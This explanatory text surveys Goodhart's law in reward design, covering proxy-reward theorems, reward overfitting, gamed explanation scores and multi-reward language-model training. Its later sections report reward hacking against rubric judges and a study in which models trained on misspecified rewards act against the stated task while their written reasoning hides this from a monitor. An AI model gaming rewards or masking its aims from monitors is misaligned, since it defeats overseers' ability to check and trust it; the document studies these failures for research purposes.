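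*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. In the regressional form, selecting for high scores also favours errors that happened to raise them. In the extremal form, optimisation leads to conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the causal form, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, and in the adversarial form, another party with different aims exploits the measure. All four can affect component charts.

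### Picking the best of 100 agents

Suppose designers train 100 agents and keep the one with the tallest safety bar. Let $G$ be an agent's true concern for safety, meaning how strongly safety guides its choices. The bar $M$ equals $G$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon$, and both $G$ and $\varepsilon$ follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since both contribute equally to the differences between bars, half of any bar's height is, on average, error:

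$$M = G + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \tfrac{1}{2}M$$

Among 100 agents, the tallest bar averages about 3.5, of which only about 1.8 is true concern. Among 10,000 agents, it averages 5.4, of which 2.7 is true concern. Selecting from more agents produces a better agent, but its bar also overstates its true concern by more.

This regressional form is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest form. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) points out that the option with the highest score is still the best choice when nothing else is wrong. In the example, an agent picked at random would have a concern of 0 on average. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* expresses doubt that Goodhart's original law was about this effect.

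The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 49 bars in 50 are exact, and a fault adds 7 to the remaining one. The errors have about the same standard deviation as before, but a batch of 100 agents has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty bar, and the tallest bar is then almost certainly a faulty one. The chosen agent's true concern for safety averages only about 0.8. Among the tallest bars, taller ones tend to go with less concern for safety. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar reversal for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Component values can contain errors this large, such as the big positive values that Juozapaitis and colleagues found for a penalty that can only be negative.

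### Outside the usual range

Suppose designers measure a car's safety on the motorway by its distance from the car ahead. In ordinary traffic, 60 metres is safer than 20. The designers keep raising the weight of this component because its bar on the chart keeps growing. Eventually the agent drives at 40 km/h with an empty road ahead. The safety bar is taller than ever, but the car is now a hazard because faster drivers have to brake hard behind it.

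Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes of this extremal form. A simple measure may approximate the goal well only in the range people have observed, or the relationship between the two may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose an option with a high score, but not so high that it leads far outside the conditions in which the measure proved reliable. For the car, a safety bar higher than any seen before would be a reason to check how it drives.

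### Changing the measure instead of the agent

When the designers of the fork mistakenly give danger a weight of 0.5, the agent goes left and takes X. The RDX of left over right is food +3 and danger −1.5. Suppose two designers try to remove the negative danger entry. Ana restores the weight to 1 and retrains the agent, which now takes Y. Ben decides that the alarms at X are false and stops counting them. His retrained agent still takes X, which is as dangerous as before.

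| Version | Path | RDX: food | RDX: danger | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, weight 0.5 | Left, then X | +3 | −1.5 | −5 |
| Ana: weight 1 | Left, then Y | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Ben: alarms at X not counted | Left, then X | +3 | +1 | −5 |

Ben's chart looks the best of the three because it shows no disadvantage. A team that chose the agent with the best-looking chart would reject the only safe agent.

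Tuning an agent until its components look right is the causal form of the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a teacher who raises students' grades without the students learning more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less blunt example, in which a learned reward favours long answers because informative answers tend to be longer, so selecting for this reward produces longer answers that are no better. According to Garrabrant, the causal form doesn't arise when people only choose among existing options. Picking one of 100 finished agents can't change how any of them behaves or how its bar came about, but editing a component's definition can stop the bar from reflecting the agent's behaviour.

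In the adversarial form, someone else responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. With component charts, the other party might be a team that needs a good chart to get its agent approved, or an agent capable enough to work out what inspectors look for. Garrabrant suggests that keeping the measure secret can help against people, but probably not against a far more intelligent opponent.

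### When can an agent safely optimise a proxy?

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward must meet a strict condition to be unhackable. They assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the problem.

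Their cleaning robot shows why random policies matter. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning just the attic every day scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic on nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day lowers the proxy score to 0.9 but raises the true reward to 1.9.

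Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies, such as 100 finished agents, has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided that at least two of the agents behave differently. But to confirm that a particular proxy is unhackable, designers would need to know how the true reward ranks the agents.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. In small generated environments, such as grids and trees, they paired random true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real projects.

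Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point in a region with flat walls, and its position represents how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each reward increases in a particular direction. Suppose the true reward increases towards the east and the proxy towards the north-east. Training first moves the policy north-east, which raises both rewards. If the policy then reaches a wall that runs north-north-west, training can still raise the proxy by moving the policy along the wall, but every step takes it further west and lowers the true reward.

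Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a share of the fastest possible gain, falls below $\sin\theta$. In the example, $\theta$ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy gains only 0.38 per unit along the wall, so training stops there.

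The rule kept true reward from falling in every experiment, but it stopped many runs that would have kept improving. Stopping early lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

*Correlated Proxies* starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ in the situations this policy encounters. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be a new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $\Delta$ its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Then

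$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from that of the base policy. The new policy must also never do anything that the base policy never does. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if $\chi^2$ is 1. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the old one.

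The result suggests penalising an agent for straying from familiar situations. In the traffic simulation, where stopping cars before the merge raises the average speed, ordinary training on the proxy lowered the true reward from −2,280 to −57,380. Training with the penalty raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. However, the penalty strength was chosen from those tried because it gave the highest true reward, which a designer usually can't measure so easily. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy, and proves that optimising the corrected version can't leave the agent worse than the base policy.

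### From rewards to charts

These results apply directly to part of the tuning loop. When a designer changes a weight, the agent trains on a new total reward, which is a proxy as the theorems define it.

The theorems don't apply directly to the designer's choice of a chart, because they assume that a policy's score depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. Charts don't meet this condition, because agents that behave identically can have different charts, as the four learning rules at the fork did. A designer may also judge a chart by the length of its MSX or by which bar is tallest, and neither is a sum of rewards. It is reasonable to expect similar trouble from strong selection on charts, but only by analogy, since the proofs don't cover this case. The calculation with 100 agents still applies in full, because it holds for any score with that kind of error.

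### How experts tune rewards

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the conditions under which its designer tuned it. In the Hungry Thirsty domain, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how many steps the trained agents spent not hungry, then repeated the ranking with different learning settings. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and no change of discount factor or learning rate gave more than 0.12. One reward produced about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. In a test of 107 rewards written by experts, changing the learning algorithm also reshuffled the ranking, with tau between −0.08 and 0.25.

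Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward in the setting where its designer tuned it but does worse across settings in general. They didn't examine component charts, but component values depend on the policy, so a chart that looks right for an agent trained with one algorithm is weak evidence about an agent trained with another.

They then gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Sixteen (53 per cent) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, so even a perfectly trained agent would do the wrong thing in some layouts of food and water.

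To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had overfitted, meaning that one of their earlier rewards clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, so some cases may have been mild. Others were severe. For example, one participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms but submitted one that scored 1,031.

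Rewards were invalid mainly because people judged each state by itself. Most participants (83 per cent) did this, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting the 0.3 for being only hungry, even though the four values look sensible when each state is considered separately.

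Component values might help with this mistake because they add up future rewards. Booth and colleagues suggest studying whether such explanations lead to better rewards. Their experiment had no charts, so it doesn't show whether designers would have used them to find errors or to tune the agent until the charts looked right.

### Gaming a score for explanations

Designers might score a chart numerically instead of judging it by eye, but they can game a score too. For example, if charts with fewer bars score higher, designers can get the best score by merging all the components into one, which leaves a single bar that shows only the total reward.

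Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, studied text classifiers whose predictions come with highlighted words as an explanation. One common score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the tester deletes the highlighted words. If confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score is 0.3. A larger drop is supposed to mean that the highlighted words mattered more to the prediction.

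Hsia and colleagues added a program that detects when words are missing from a text and sets the confidence to zero. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlighted words for complete reviews. They also combined comprehensiveness with a score for how well the highlighted words support the prediction on their own. With the program, randomly highlighted words got a combined score of 0.77, compared with 0.37 for the best ordinary method without it.

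They manipulated the scores on purpose, so the experiment shows what is possible, not what developers usually do. It also concerns highlighted words, not reward components. But they exploited a general weakness, which is that the score depends on how a model reacts to altered inputs it would never see in normal use. The fidelity score that Lu and colleagues used for learned reward components also relies on hiding part of an agent's input.

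Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful if serious efforts to improve the score also produce the improvement people want, as happened with error rates in image recognition.

### Letting a separate test decide

Component charts have led to improvements. In the clearest cases, the components suggested a change and another measurement showed whether it worked. MacGlashan and colleagues checked their new input for Lunar Lander against the rewards the lander actually received, and judged the gradual penalty for falling by how far the robots walked. *Eureka* gave GPT-4 a log of the components but picked the best reward by the robot's score on the task.

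Garrabrant explains that if designers choose an agent with one measure and then evaluate it with another whose errors are independent, the second measure gives a fair estimate. Suppose the designers of the 100 agents run a separate safety test on the winner, with an independent error of the same size as the bar's. The winner's test result and true concern will both average 1.8, while its bar averages 3.5.

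The errors must be independent, because a second test that counts the same alarms would repeat any mistake in the first. Ben's agent would pass a test based on his new alarm count but fail one that recorded injuries.

The test also stops being a fair check once designers use it for selection. Suppose they run it on all 100 agents and keep the one with the highest average of bar and test. They get a better agent, with a true concern of about 2.0, but its average score is about 3.1, which is again too high. To find out how good this agent is, they need a new test that they didn't use to choose it.

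Finally, the test has to cover the conditions the agent will face. Of the 16 experts with invalid rewards, 11 had written a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. Testing only the easier layouts would have missed all 11 errors. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) likewise argues that a high score on a fixed benchmark can't show how a system will perform once conditions change. Skalse and colleagues recommend training with a learned reward only in a safe, controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment. For a tuned agent, validation should include the unusual situations the tuning has led it into, such as the empty stretch of motorway ahead of the slow car.

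## Do the same problems arise in language models trained on several rewards?

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. Many of the problems found in game-playing agents and robots also occur in these models. However, a language model's component scores are ratings of an existing answer, whereas the component values in those agents and robots are predictions of the reward an action will bring.

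### Where the components come from

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers score several attributes of each answer with a reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that rates an answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The total reward is the average of the five ratings, so each attribute contributes a fifth of its score. An earlier model, ArmoRM, scores 19 attributes and changes their weights from prompt to prompt, so the same score on an attribute can add more to the total in one conversation than in another.

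Other developers use a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the risk of dehydration". Another language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A third approach adds up terms that a program can calculate, such as a point for a correct answer and a penalty for each use of a search tool.

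Many training methods learn no forecast of future reward at all. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to the same prompt and converts each total reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely. GRPO learns no component values, so it provides no RDX between possible next words.

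One can still subtract the scores of two finished answers. Suppose answer A scores 5 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 3 for coverage, while B scores 3, 5 and 5, and the other two attributes are equal. Subtracting A's scores from B's and dividing by five gives −0.4 for accuracy, +0.4 for clarity and +0.4 for coverage. These differences explain why the reward model ranks B higher, but not why the language model wrote B, because the scores aren't used to choose its words.

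### Easy components rise first

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a small language model that answers questions with the help of a search tool. Its reward started with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the answer's words match the correct answer. The model earned more if the retrieved passages supported its answer, and lost reward for heavy tool use, repeated queries and malformed commands.

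After 500 training steps, the model gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8 per cent of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9 per cent, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. The model earned reward for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong, and searching well was easier than answering correctly. Training later broke down, and did so again after Verma doubled the maximum length.

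Verma then made the other terms depend on correctness. If $B$ is their sum and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the new reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

With $B = 0.5$, a completely wrong answer used to earn 0.5 and now earns nothing, while a perfect answer earns about 1.37. The formula also cancels penalties on wrong answers, so a wrong answer after twenty searches scores the same as one after a single search. The model performed worse in a comparison run without this gate. When F1 was the only reward, training collapsed and the model searched far too much, so the extra components were useful once they depended on correctness. Verma had not finished the experiments that remove one component at a time, so each one's contribution is still uncertain.

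*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in mathematics. The models earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within 100 training steps, while correctness initially fell. For a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, training with GRPO cut the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent.

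Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by less than 1.5 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gap in difficulty between the two rewards. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than reducing its weight. With GRPO, accuracy rose to 53.3 per cent, although 29.2 per cent of answers were now too long.

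A log of the separate components can expose this kind of failure, because the neglected component has its own curve.

### One feature can lift several scores

Correlated scores are harder to notice because all the bars may rise together. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by the language model GPT-4o using factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain correlations between scores. Correctness, completeness and style each had a loading of about 0.8 on the same factor, where a loading of 1 would mean that the score moves exactly with the factor. Someone who saw high bars for all three might think there were three separate reasons to prefer an answer when there was mostly one.

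More recent judges don't always have this problem. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely a judge's scores for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency agreed with one another. The average agreement was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Both models distinguished between the criteria about as much as human experts did, while crowd workers gave nearly the same score for all four.

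*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 essay-grading models for a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate traits. When the models scored the same traits as two trained human raters, none showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human. Model judges therefore don't always give correlated scores, and human raters can give them too.

Length is a common hidden feature. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that it correlated most strongly with how factual and how diverse people considered an answer. A measure of information density had almost no association with perceived factuality. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to give longer answers higher factuality scores.

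*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, found a correlation of 0.43 between length and score among replies to the same task. The correlation was strongest for compassionate engagement and absent for avoiding harmful responses. Part of it is legitimate, because including a safety plan or a crisis line's number makes a reply longer. Adjusting the scores to remove the whole correlation would therefore penalise some of the content that clinicians ask for.

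The structure of a reward model can also link its scores. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), every attribute score comes from the same internal representation $f$, a list of numbers that encodes the prompt and the answer:

$$r_k = w_k^{\top} f$$

If lengthening an answer changes the shared representation $f$ by $\Delta$, score $k$ changes by $w_k^{\top}\Delta$, which can be positive for several attributes at once. But a shared representation doesn't force the scores to move together. ProbeRM's scores also share one, and when its developers made answers worse in one respect, the matching score fell the most. This is good evidence that the scores are related to the attributes they are named after. Even distinct components can add up to an inaccurate total, however. On a set of human preferences, the larger version of ProbeRM picked the preferred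 answer in 64.4 per cent of pairs, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

### When rubric scores and quality diverge

Training can exploit biases in a judge that do little harm when the judge only grades answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. The bias can include higher scores for long answers or for answers that say they are correct. Training can then raise the score by increasing the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

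In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three more capable models check the results. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the checkers' scores levelled off. On the medical questions, among the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three checkers rejected grew from 39 to 65 per cent. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

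Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

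The rubrics may explain why. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Meeting more criteria of the first kind was associated with longer answers that made more claims, and incorrect claims also became more common over training. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. They would need to change the rubrics and retrain the model to establish the cause.

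A chart of these criteria would look reassuring because it would show many scores rising but would not show rambling. A chart of the COVID simulation that left out political cost would have the same problem.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that leaves the rubric unchanged. Throughout training, they graded answers with both the weaker judge that supplied the reward and a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. A constant bias in either judge could not make the scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that changed with the model's style could.

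One remedy is to remove a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward every time. All answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria at that step, so their rewards remain comparable.

| Qwen3-8B, stronger judge's score | Full rubric | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2% | 31.5% |
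| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best score | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. On science questions, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could check the score regularly with the stronger judge might get much of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

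Dropping similar criteria together helped further. Suppose three criteria all reward clear organisation, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped at a given step. If they are dropped independently, at least one still rewards organisation 87.5 per cent of the time. If they are dropped together, organisation goes unrewarded half the time. Grouping them addresses the same double counting that arises when a driving reward penalises collisions and repair costs separately.

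Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers to a prompt differ most. Its final score in medicine was 27.0 per cent, lower than with no intervention. They suggest the method may have concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to game.

### How normalisation changes the weights

Even if every component is accurate, its stated weight may not be the weight it has in training. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, then divides by the standard deviation of the totals within the group of answers. Liu and colleagues illustrate the result with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the other answer earns both, so earning the second reward doesn't change how strongly the model learns.

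Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a trivial component. Suppose four answers all get a full rubric score of 1, and two of them lose 0.01 for length. Their advantages are +0.87 for the shorter answers and −0.87 for the longer ones. Without a length penalty, the advantages would be the same if two answers met every rubric criterion and the other two met none. A penalty of 0.01 on one prompt can therefore have as much effect as the entire rubric on another. This can matter in practice, because *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a rubric judge often gave full credit to every answer to a prompt, so that only length penalties or other terms could separate them.

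To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them up. In the example with two answers, earning both rewards now gives advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. On a tool-calling task, GDPO raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and its compliance with the required format from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over five runs. A version that only left out the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

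In the mathematics task, GDPO with a length reward given only for correct answers scored 57.7 per cent on AIME, compared with 53.3 per cent for GRPO with the same reward. GDPO also produced fewer overlong answers. The benefit may not extend to every task, since Verma calls GDPO "the per-channel idea that failed".

Under GDPO, the effective weights also differ from the stated ones. A component with stated weight $w_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group has an effective weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$, before a final rescaling that affects all rewards alike. Suppose format and correctness each have a stated weight of 1, and 15 of 16 answers follow the format while 8 are correct. The standard deviations are 0.25 and about 0.52, so following the format raises an answer's advantage by 4, and being correct raises it by about 1.9. Format therefore counts about twice as much as correctness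 for this prompt.

A chart of average scores doesn't show how much each component affects learning. If every answer follows the format, the average format score is at its maximum, but format has no effect on learning, just as the delivery robot's largest component had no effect on its choice. To see what a component contributes, developers would have to log how much it varies between answers to the same prompt and how much of each advantage comes from it.

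### Testing whether a split describes anything real

Reward models can also split preferences by person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate what a population of users has in common from what is particular to each user. An existing reward model converts an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$. The reward for user $u$ is then

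$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

The columns of $V$ are directions that any user can value or dislike, $\bar w$ holds the shared weights, and $\delta_u$ holds the user's differences from them. This explanation is appealing because $\bar w$ would describe what everybody wants and $\delta_u$ would describe what makes each person different.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can find such differences by building an artificial population of 60 users with known and often opposing tastes. A user's own direction predicted their held-out choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's direction did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's choices, the advantage was about zero. Removing all the individual terms lowered accuracy on Community Alignment by only 0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19).

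The shared part predicted choices in Community Alignment about 3 points more accurately than the original reward model. But the individual terms did not reliably improve predictions, even for the users with the most data. For new users, learning individual terms from five comparisons made predictions slightly worse.

Without these tests, readers could easily have mistaken the individual terms for findings. The method produces a direction for every user, whether or not that user's tastes are distinctive enough to detect. A reader could label the directions and tell a plausible story about each person. A good fit to the training data can also be very misleading. An older method, LoRe, predicted 99.5 per cent of the training choices correctly but only 61 per cent of new ones.

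The artificial population matters because a result of zero could also mean that the method is too weak. Eldagla and colleagues also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so there was enough data per user to recover a signal of that kind. They don't conclude that people have no individual tastes. The method could have missed weaker preferences or ones that the reward model encodes differently.

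Prediction also can't determine how to label the components. If the columns of $V$ are mixed and the weights adjusted to compensate, every user's reward stays the same, much as one can move reward between food and danger at the fork. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only combined directions, which this mixing doesn't change. Even these directions are hard to name. The researchers compared the shared direction with directions for named concepts, which they derived from text written by a language model. Using a different model to write the text shifted the concept directions by more than the similarities they were trying to measure.

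### Written reasoning under a misspecified reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not be reliable enough to replace component scores as an explanation. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that a reward based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish faithful reasoning from a shortcut to the same result.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tested how well a model's written reasoning reveals a faulty reward. Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of a model on a true reward that matched the stated task and another on a misspecified reward that favoured different behaviour. Both copies received the same prompts. The experiment covered three models and three tasks: writing to a length limit, comparing two answers, and programming. A separate language model, the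 monitor, read the task and the reasoning but not the final answer, then judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated aim.

On average, models trained on the misspecified rewards went against the stated aim in 87 per cent of their answers, compared with 5 per cent for the other copies. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of these cases. In their reasoning, the models mostly continued to discuss the task as stated, while their answers followed the reward. A more capable monitor improved detection only modestly. In the writing task, monitoring remained poor on average when the researchers removed the length limit from the prompt, so it can fail even when the prompt doesn't openly contradict the reward.

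Yan and Hewitt then had a language model infer from sampled answers and their scores what the reward favoured, without access to the true reward. They retrained the models with this description in half of the sampled attempts, so that the models learned to mention the reward in their reasoning. The monitor now flagged 85 per cent of the answers that went against the stated aim. The models still gave such answers 79 per cent of the time, since the retraining did not correct the reward. The retraining also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the task of comparing two answers.
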